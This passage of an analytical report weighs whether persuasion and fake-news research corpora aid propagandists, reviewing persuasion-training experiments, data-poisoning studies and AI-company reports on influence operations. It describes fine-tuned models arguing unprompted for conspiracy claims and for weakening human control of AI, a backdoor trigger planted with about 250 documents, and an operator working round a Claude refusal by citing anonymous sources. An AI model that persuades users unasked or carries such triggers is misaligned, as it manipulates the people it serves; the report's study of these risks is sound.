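False claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. The team told the large Llama model to use fabricated information in some conversations. Its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. In Anthropic's test of single messages, by contrast, arguments were most persuasive when the model could invent evidence. People in a conversation can question a doubtful claim, which may explain part of the difference.

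The reward model also favoured replies with more checkable claims, about 1.15 more per conversation. Across instructions, each extra claim was associated with roughly 0.3 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model was probably responding to other qualities as well.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that conversations combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. These conversations contained about 22 factual claims each, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate.

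### Conversation and static text

Persuaficial contains single texts rather than conversations. In the first experiment, some participants read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The team contacted participants again a month later.

| What people received | Effect at once | Effect a month later |
|---|---|---|
| a conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 points | 3.2 points |
| a 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 |

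Conversation was clearly more persuasive at first, and the gap was similar, at 3.6 points, in a test with the newer GPT-4.5. But the advantage had almost disappeared after a month. The figures after a month are less precise, and the true effect of the message could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 points, but there is little sign that a conversation has a larger lasting effect than a page of text.

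Someone who wants to influence a vote tomorrow would find a model that can hold a conversation more useful than a file of messages. A corpus like Persuaficial would train such a model poorly because it has no examples of how to answer an objection. It might be better for training a model to write single posts, but Hackenburg and colleagues trained their models only on conversations and tested them only in conversations, so their results don't show whether it is.

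### Training on Anthropic's dataset

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested what a public dataset can add. They trained a small version of Llama 3.1 in three stages and tested it after each one:

- it first learned to imitate web pages that promote conspiracy theories;
- it then learned to imitate the arguments in Anthropic's dataset;
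- finally, it learned from pairs of those arguments to favour the one that had moved its reader further.

Only the last stage used the readers' ratings. Each pair contained two arguments for the same claim, and their effects had to differ by more than two points on Anthropic's seven-point scale.

The team then recruited 835 Americans and assigned each to one of five groups. Everyone read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether the US should keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The models tailored their texts to each reader's profile, while everyone in the control group read the same neutral texts.

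| What people read | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| neutral text | 0.056 |
| model trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| the same model, also trained on Anthropic's arguments | 0.178 |
| the same model, also trained on the readers' ratings | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

These changes are on the team's own rating scale, so they can't be compared with Hackenburg and colleagues' points. Training on the arguments increased the average change from 0.103 to 0.178. The difference is 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. The ratings added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations).

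This apparently direct evidence that a public dataset makes a model more persuasive has a serious gap, because no group read texts by the base model as it was before the conspiracy training. Conspiracy pages are poor preparation for writing a short argument about arts education, so the second stage may mainly have restored ability lost in the first. A propagandist would want to know whether the dataset improves the model they already have, and the experiment can't show that.

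The GPT-4 result is also odd. The model was given a persuasive instruction and the same personal details as the other models, yet its texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones. In the trials described earlier, models of that generation moved opinions by several points. Either these texts were unusually weak, or the experiment measured persuasion poorly.

In a supplementary analysis, Dalmiere and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 outperformed neutral text by 0.127 among people with a typical starting opinion, although the two groups' average changes were almost identical. They don't explain how both results can be right, which adds to the doubt.

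The team didn't preregister the study, meaning it didn't publish its plan before collecting data. It calls this an oversight and says it had fixed its hypotheses and analysis in advance, but readers can't verify that claim.

No ethics board reviewed the experiment. The team said this was because it only collected questionnaire data and did not intervene in people's lives. That understates what the experiment involved, which was showing people political texts designed to change their minds, some of them written by a model trained on conspiracy theories. The participants did consent, and the team debriefed them afterwards.

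### Persuasion that nobody requested

A model might also start to argue with people without being told to. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless training data could cause this.

They also used Anthropic's dataset, but first removed all 280 arguments that models had written with permission to invent evidence. This left about 1,000 arguments on uncontroversial topics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to answer each claim with an argument for it.

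The test used 600 new claims in six categories. For each claim, a simulated user expressed doubt, and the model replied without any instruction to persuade. Another model then judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user to accept the claim. The table gives the share of replies that did so in five of the categories.

| Type of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
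| harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| clearly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

No real person read the replies, so these are only attempts at persuasion. The original model usually acknowledged several points of view, while the trained one tended to pick a side and argue for it. In one example, it told a user who saw no difference between fresh and bottled juice that the taste of fresh juice was "simply unparalleled".

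For comparison, Chang and colleagues trained another copy of the model on replies written to sound evil. It argued for conspiracy theories 70% of the time and for clearly harmful acts 82% of the time. The ordinary arguments therefore had nearly as much effect on conspiracy theories as the evil replies did, but hardly any on harmful acts.

This suggests that the ordinary arguments didn't make the model malicious. Every training example paired a claim with an argument in its favour, so the model may simply have learned to defend whatever claim was under discussion. If so, a developer could reduce the problem by adding examples in which the model rejects a bad claim or gives a balanced answer, which Chang and colleagues didn't try.

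The study covered only one model and one persuasion dataset, and nobody checked the judging model's decisions. The judging model also counted only attempts to persuade the user towards a claim, which excluded cases where the trained model argued against a conspiracy theory. The figures may therefore understate how argumentative the trained model had become.

### How the three results fit together

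The results appear to conflict. Imitation barely helped in the largest experiment, but it seemed to help in Dalmiere and colleagues' study and had a large effect in Chang and colleagues' study.

The most likely explanation is that imitation changes a model's habits more than it improves its skill. Hackenburg and colleagues had already told every model to persuade, so a stronger habit of arguing could add little. Chang and colleagues gave no such instruction, so the habit showed up clearly. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, and training on the arguments may have taught it to write a short, relevant case again.

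The University of Zurich's experiment on ChangeMyView fits this explanation. The model trained on successful comments earned fewer deltas than models given only instructions.

If this is right, a propagandist gains very little from plain texts, because instructing a model can produce the same habit. The texts pose more of a risk to a careless developer, who might train a customer-service model on persuasive examples and end up with one that argues with its users. A good test would compare people's reactions to three versions of one model: unmodified, trained on a public corpus, and instructed to persuade without that training.

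All three teams used models from 2025 or earlier. Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, criticizes persuasion research in general for examining mostly older models. Newer models may gain less from persuasion training, since the commercial models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments gained less than the Llama models.

### Whether outcome labels matter more than texts

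There is some evidence that measurements of belief change are more valuable than persuasive texts, but it is weaker than the difference between 0.26 and 2.32 points makes it look.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared two ways of using outcome labels. Training a model to imitate conversations in which people's views had shifted unusually far achieved almost nothing, but using the labels to train a second model that scored new replies worked. A dataset of "winning" arguments may therefore be less dangerous than it sounds, unless it also records enough outcomes to train a scoring model.

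The experiment also didn't test having a GPT-4o without training on belief change choose between the drafts, so part of the small model's gain may have come from having a much stronger model select its replies. The labels probably contributed too, because Anthropic found that models without such training were poor at predicting which arguments would persuade people, but the experiment can't show how much.

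Dalmiere and colleagues found no clear gain from the ratings in their last stage, which is evidence against the idea. They note that the model may already have learned most of what it could from the dataset in the earlier stage, and that a non-significant result doesn't prove the ratings were useless.

Label quality may also matter. Most readers in Anthropic's study changed their rating by one point or not at all, so pairs that differ by more than two points often include someone who reacted unusually. The model may have learned as much about unusual readers as about good arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model had more than 14 times as many labelled examples, which would have averaged out many of these unusual reactions.

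Labels therefore seem useful when there are tens of thousands of them, they come from the kind of conversation the model will have, and the developer uses them to score new replies. Anthropic's dataset doesn't meet the first two conditions for training a persuasive chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations come much closer, but the team withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. It released summary data and analysis code, so other researchers can reproduce the main results. Withholding the conversations also keeps the most useful training material from propagandists, although preventing misuse wasn't the stated reason.

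#### Simulated readers

A developer without labels might use a model in place of a human reader. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, took claims from Anthropic's dataset, the ChangeMyView dataset and two other debate collections. One model wrote an argument for a claim, a second read it and chose a position, and the first received a reward when the second moved towards the claim.

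After this training, a very small Llama model persuaded simulated readers about as well as much larger models. The improvement carried over to simulated readers based on other models. Cheng and You asked 45 people to check 149 of the conversations, and their answers suggested that the simulated readers had changed their positions in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts.

But nobody measured whether the trained model could persuade real people. It may have learned to exploit tendencies that language models share and people don't. If the method does work on people, human labels will become less valuable. So will the texts, because Cheng and You mainly needed the claims, and anyone can write a list of debatable claims.

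Better simulations could further reduce the need for human labels. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes training three small models to change their beliefs in the ways that several theories of human judgement predict, including theories in which people see what they want to see. Developers would still need measurements from real readers to find out which theory is right.

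### What outcome labels cost

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee but don't state the amount in their account of the methods. A rough estimate is still possible:

cost = number of labels × hours per label × hourly pay × (1 + platform fee)

The estimate below assumes pay of $12 an hour and a platform fee of one third. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the surveys before and after might add another six. Reading one of Anthropic's arguments and rating a claim twice might take four minutes.

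| Dataset | Labels | Time per label | Total cost | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ratings | 3,939 | 4 minutes | about $4,200 | $1.07 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations | 56,283 | 15 minutes | about $225,000 | $4.00 |

If each label took twice as long, the totals would double. Researchers' salaries are extra, and so is the cost of running the models.

A labelled conversation therefore costs at least 300 times as much as regenerating a text in Persuaficial. Labels cost even more if people do the persuading. In the 2026 study *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, persuaders could earn a bonus of $1 for every 20 points they moved the other person, up to $5.

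Publishing Anthropic's ratings saved a potential manipulator only a few thousand dollars, whereas publishing 56,283 labelled conversations would save a couple of hundred thousand dollars and months of work. A government could afford to produce that data itself, but a small group of scammers probably couldn't, so open release would enable more people to train such a reward model.

The labels improved a small Llama model from 2024 by about three points. A propagandist could get a similar improvement by switching to a stronger model, so the labels would mainly help someone who has to run a small model on their own equipment.

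Some labels are free to collect, such as ChangeMyView's deltas and the likes on social media posts. Dalmiere and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author that were similar in meaning and posted at similar times but had very different numbers of likes. Singh's team found 1.57 million pairs and used them to train a small model to make texts more appealing. For a propagandist who wants posts to spread, likes may be a more useful measure than persuasion, even though they don't show that anyone changed their mind.

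### Training on false text by accident

A developer might also train on a synthetic corpus without knowing it. Companies collect much of their training text by copying large parts of the web, and they could pick up a public file of fake news such as MANYFAKE, whose articles carry no warning.

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that small amounts of bad text can affect a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors but did as well as other models on standard medical tests, so a developer might not notice the errors.

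In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues planted documents that taught models to write gibberish whenever they saw a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents mattered more than their share of the training data.

These results are less worrying for research corpora than they sound. Hackenburg and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 156 million. Persuaficial contains about 13 million tokens in total, and many of its texts aren't false. Alber and colleagues also concentrated their misinformation on medicine, whereas the articles in MANYFAKE cover thousands of different claims.

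Although MANYFAKE has far more articles than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, a research corpus is unlikely to have the same effect by chance. Their documents all repeated one rare phrase and trained the model to react to it in one simple way. An attacker can design documents like that.

A model is most likely to learn a false claim from a corpus when the claim is obscure, the corpus repeats it, and few other pages discuss it. In Becker and colleagues' MINT, for example, nine passages support the same wrong answer to each test question. A model trained on MINT might learn some of those answers, though most concern trivia. For well-known rumours, the training data will usually also include news reports and fact-checks that contradict the corpus.

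#### Accidents during fine-tuning

Accidents seem more likely during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. Chang and colleagues changed their model's behaviour with only about 1,000 arguments, all on harmless topics. A company that wanted a more convincing sales assistant might download the same dataset, see nothing objectionable in it and never test the resulting model on conspiracy theories. Chang and colleagues recommend that companies and policymakers consider disclosure rules for this kind of training, and tests for unprompted persuasion.

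Checking a dataset for false statements may not be enough. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes small models trained on replies that reflected either a negative or a positive belief, for example about the speaker's own worth. In three training runs with a Llama model, the version trained on the negative belief about worth was about 13 percentage points less likely to state a need and 11 to 13 points more likely to stop after being told it was wrong.

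The researchers trained these models deliberately, so the results don't show how a few scraped files would affect a model. But they suggest that a model can learn an attitude from examples of how someone reacts. Many ChangeMyView comments are in the first person, so a developer who fine-tuned a model on rewrites of them would need to check the model's behaviour as well as the facts in the texts.

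#### Marker strings

Dataset creators can make accidental training less likely by adding a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else on the web. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete every document that contains it.

Outsiders can also use the string to test whether a model was trained on a document that contained it. A model that can complete the string from its first few characters almost certainly was. Failure to complete it proves little, because the model may have been trained on the text without memorising the string.

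BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, popularised the practice of putting a marker string in dataset files so that developers can keep them out of training data. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data despite the marker. The method depends on every developer looking for the string, and no general rule requires them to.

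If the creators put the string only in a dataset's description, copies of the texts won't include it. Putting it in every text is safer, but it could spoil detection tests, as a printed warning could. Users would have to remove the string before testing, and some might publish the cleaned version.

A marker string is worth adding to any corpus of false text because it takes almost no effort and helps developers who want to avoid the material, although it won't stop a propagandist from using it.

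Gated access is better at preventing accidental collection by web crawlers than at stopping a determined manipulator. Crawlers normally can't log in and accept terms, so even a form that approves everyone would keep most of them out. That is the stronger argument for putting a corpus like MANYFAKE behind a registration page. The creators could also put the files in a password-protected archive and print the password beside the link, which would keep the texts away from most crawlers without making researchers wait for approval.

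## What observed influence operations use

The best evidence on whether propagandists want research datasets comes from AI companies and investigators who have caught influence operations. Trials and training experiments measure only what persuasive text can do under controlled conditions. As far as the companies and investigators could tell, none of the operations below used a published persuasion or misinformation dataset. The operators rewrote current news, copied real articles, worked from their own talking points or paid people to write.

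AI companies often rate an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it appears on several platforms but does not reach real communities. Higher categories mean wider exposure. The scale does not measure whether anyone believes the content.

### Copied scholarship

One Russian operation reused other people's texts. It promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. As OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. One article on migration policy appeared under the name of an Australian food scientist.

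The operators used ChatGPT to write short posts that promoted the website, not to write the articles. They told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Most of these posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

The copied articles made the institute look like a serious research body. Persuaficial's texts would have been useless for this because they don't come from a respected author or publisher. But the case also shows that some operators still copy text from the web when a chatbot could write it cheaply, so someone might copy a corpus too.

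### Hired researchers and invented journalists

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 reached further. In Latin America, Russian operators ran a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center through a fictitious leader, Mia Clark. Much of what the center published was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

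The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording that the group released during protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five.

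The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, in roughly a dozen outlets. Mina reported in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026) that one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had a column in a small Florida newspaper. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors and generate batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four.

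The comments attracted few likes, views or replies, but one outlet that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same people used the same chatbot for both, so the difference in potential reach came mainly from the editors who accepted the articles. However, Johnson notes that the articles often drew little reaction too.

These were the first high-impact ratings OpenAI had reported. None of the five operations in its 2024 report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, had scored above Category Two. Some operations using AI have therefore now reached the public. But AI-written text doesn't seem to explain the change, since the operation with the higher rating relied heavily on human staff. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

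### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows what the operators gave Claude to work from and how they distributed the results. The attributions are Anthropic's.

| Operation | Material the operators supplied | Distribution | Category |
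|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | talking points | local radio station, Telegram, news outlets | Four |
| staff and contractors of Russian state media | newswires, Telegram posts, polls | Sputnik, RIA Novosti, RT | no rating |
| three Iranian state-aligned institutions | official bulletins and doctrine | Iranian messaging channels, social media | Three |
| operation linked to UAE officials | a doctrine file and current topics | about 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
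| one supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League | a program that requested fake news in batches | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok videos | Three |
| French advertising agency | real news articles | about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | news articles, census and voter data | about 1,000 fake accounts, a fake news site | Two |
| network linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | the group's doctrine, an activist's posts | the group's own broadcasters and accounts | Two |
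| political marketer in Kenya | talking points, hashtags, draft tweets | fake accounts and local influencers | One |

The French agency worked much as researchers do when they build a synthetic corpus. It had Claude rewrite the same article in opposite political directions for different audiences. But it started from news reports that suited its campaigns, which a fixed dataset can't supply. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response.

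The network linked to the MEK had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then pose as him in conversations with his contacts. The operators could imitate him by giving the model examples of his writing, without training it. A general collection of persuasive texts would not have worked, because the operators needed to sound like one particular person.

Claude refused some requests. In the Central African Republic, the operator asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Such refusals could push propagandists to look for text elsewhere, but a research corpus is unlikely to contain accusations against the people they want to attack.

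Most of the content that Anthropic found had little or no genuine engagement, partly because Anthropic banned several operators before they could build an audience. The widest reach came through state media, including radio and global television. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they aren't a representative sample.

### Downloaded models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, hosts its own AI models, versions of Meta's Llama 3 that no longer refuse harmful requests, according to the security company Recorded Future (2025). Cyber Security News' *Russian Fake-News Network CopyCop Added 200+ New Websites* identifies two likely candidates for the models CopyCop uses, both available for anyone to download from Hugging Face.

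CopyCop may also be the closest known case of an operation that trained a model on propaganda. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* describes the operation's models as "fine-tuned on Russian state media sources". The phrase could mean that the operators further trained a downloaded model, or it could loosely describe prompting a model to rewrite state media articles.

Some published CopyCop articles still contained a note that "this rewrite" aimed to summarise the original text clearly. Chatbots often add such notes when asked to rewrite an article, so the note is at least as consistent with ordinary prompting as with special training. If the operators did train a model, they used Russian state media, which is far more suitable material than a research corpus.

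Anthropic describes another ambiguous case, in which an operator building a surveillance platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf had Claude write posts for invented supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. Anthropic thinks the operator was probably preparing fake accounts. But it also describes the invented account names as part of a "synthetic training corpus", so the operator may have wanted the posts to train software to sort real users by their politics. Either way, the operator generated the posts instead of downloading a dataset.

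### How weak the missing evidence is

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that dataset reuse is rare. If each operation were independent, the chance of finding no case would be

P(no case found) = (1 − s × d)ⁿ

- s is the share of operations that use a research dataset.
- d is the chance that investigators notice and report it.
- n is the number of operations, here 12 (nine from Anthropic and three from OpenAI).

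If one operation in five used a dataset and investigators noticed half of these cases, there would be a 28% chance of finding none among 12 operations. If they noticed only one case in ten, the chance would be 78%. Both detection rates are guesses, but at either rate, finding no cases among 12 operations would not rule out that one in five uses a dataset.

The real detection rate depends on how someone uses the data. Investigators can recognise copied text, as they did with the Burke Institute's articles. However, those articles were copied from ordinary web pages, while a dataset's texts may be in a large file that search engines don't index.

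AI companies would probably miss such copying, because it doesn't require a chatbot. Anthropic says its visibility ends once an operation is live. An operator may also use several companies' models, so each company sees only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this use of multiple models as increasingly common. King's College London's *AI propaganda factories* points out that models run on private hardware are even harder to observe.

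Training is the hardest use to detect. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines whether propaganda was entering the web data many developers train on. Researchers gave a version of Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it reproduced the rest. Investigators could run the same test with texts from Persuaficial, but they would need access to the operator's model. Even then, as with a marker string, it would prove little if the model didn't reproduce the text.

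The missing evidence therefore counts somewhat against widespread copying of research datasets, but it is almost no help in judging whether anyone has trained a private model on them.

### AI-made misinformation in Britain

Fact-checkers see some of what the AI companies miss, because they start from content that is already circulating. The fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster studied 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* reports three main results:

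- 94 of the 112 items (84%) created a substantively false or misleading impression;
- 46 (41%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health;
- 66 (59%) had little or no such potential.

The researchers judged potential harm with a risk model rather than measuring what happened to people who saw each item. They describe the sample as a snapshot, so the percentages may not apply to AI-made misinformation in general.

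The sample consisted of videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots. A chatbot's mistake is not an influence operation, and a corpus of written texts would be little help to someone making a fake video. The sample included no machine-written articles or posts, but this doesn't show that they are rare, because fact-checkers can often find visible flaws in a fake image but may be unable to tell who or what wrote a false paragraph.

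By October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity Full Fact checked, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Full Fact's staff chose which claims to examine, so the figure does not measure AI's share of all false claims in circulation.

### Whether operators lack text, skill or audience

Few of these operators seem to be short of text. One person in Bangladesh generated at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines by rotating through 29 Claude accounts. The Russian-backed news site in *Generative propaganda* published more and covered a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI tools, although it may have changed in other ways at the same time.

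There is less evidence about persuasive skill. The operators asked for text that sounded natural or that "even village people understand", but the companies' accounts don't describe the operators testing messages on readers. The Malaysian platform tracked likes and views, and let its users set how many artificial views an account should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister. An operator who measures success this way has little need for outcome labels. A better-funded group might want them, and could test its messages where no AI company would see the tests.

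Influence operations appear to struggle most with finding an audience. OpenAI (2025) reported that one Russian operation used AI newsreaders in its videos, but by August 2025 its main X account had only 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets. In 2024, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not distribution, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. The operations that have reached more people since then mostly had a radio station, a state broadcaster, cooperative editors or local staff. CopyCop relies on influencers and other Russian networks to spread its articles, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*.

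Reach is still a poor measure of influence. A government may deny a rumour that few people believed, and the denial can introduce it to people who hadn't heard it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it is uncertain whether these campaigns change public opinion.

Operators are also beginning to use AI to help with distribution. The Malaysian platform, built with Claude, made its fake accounts behave like ordinary users for a while before deploying them. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social networks. Neither example shows that automation can attract a real audience.
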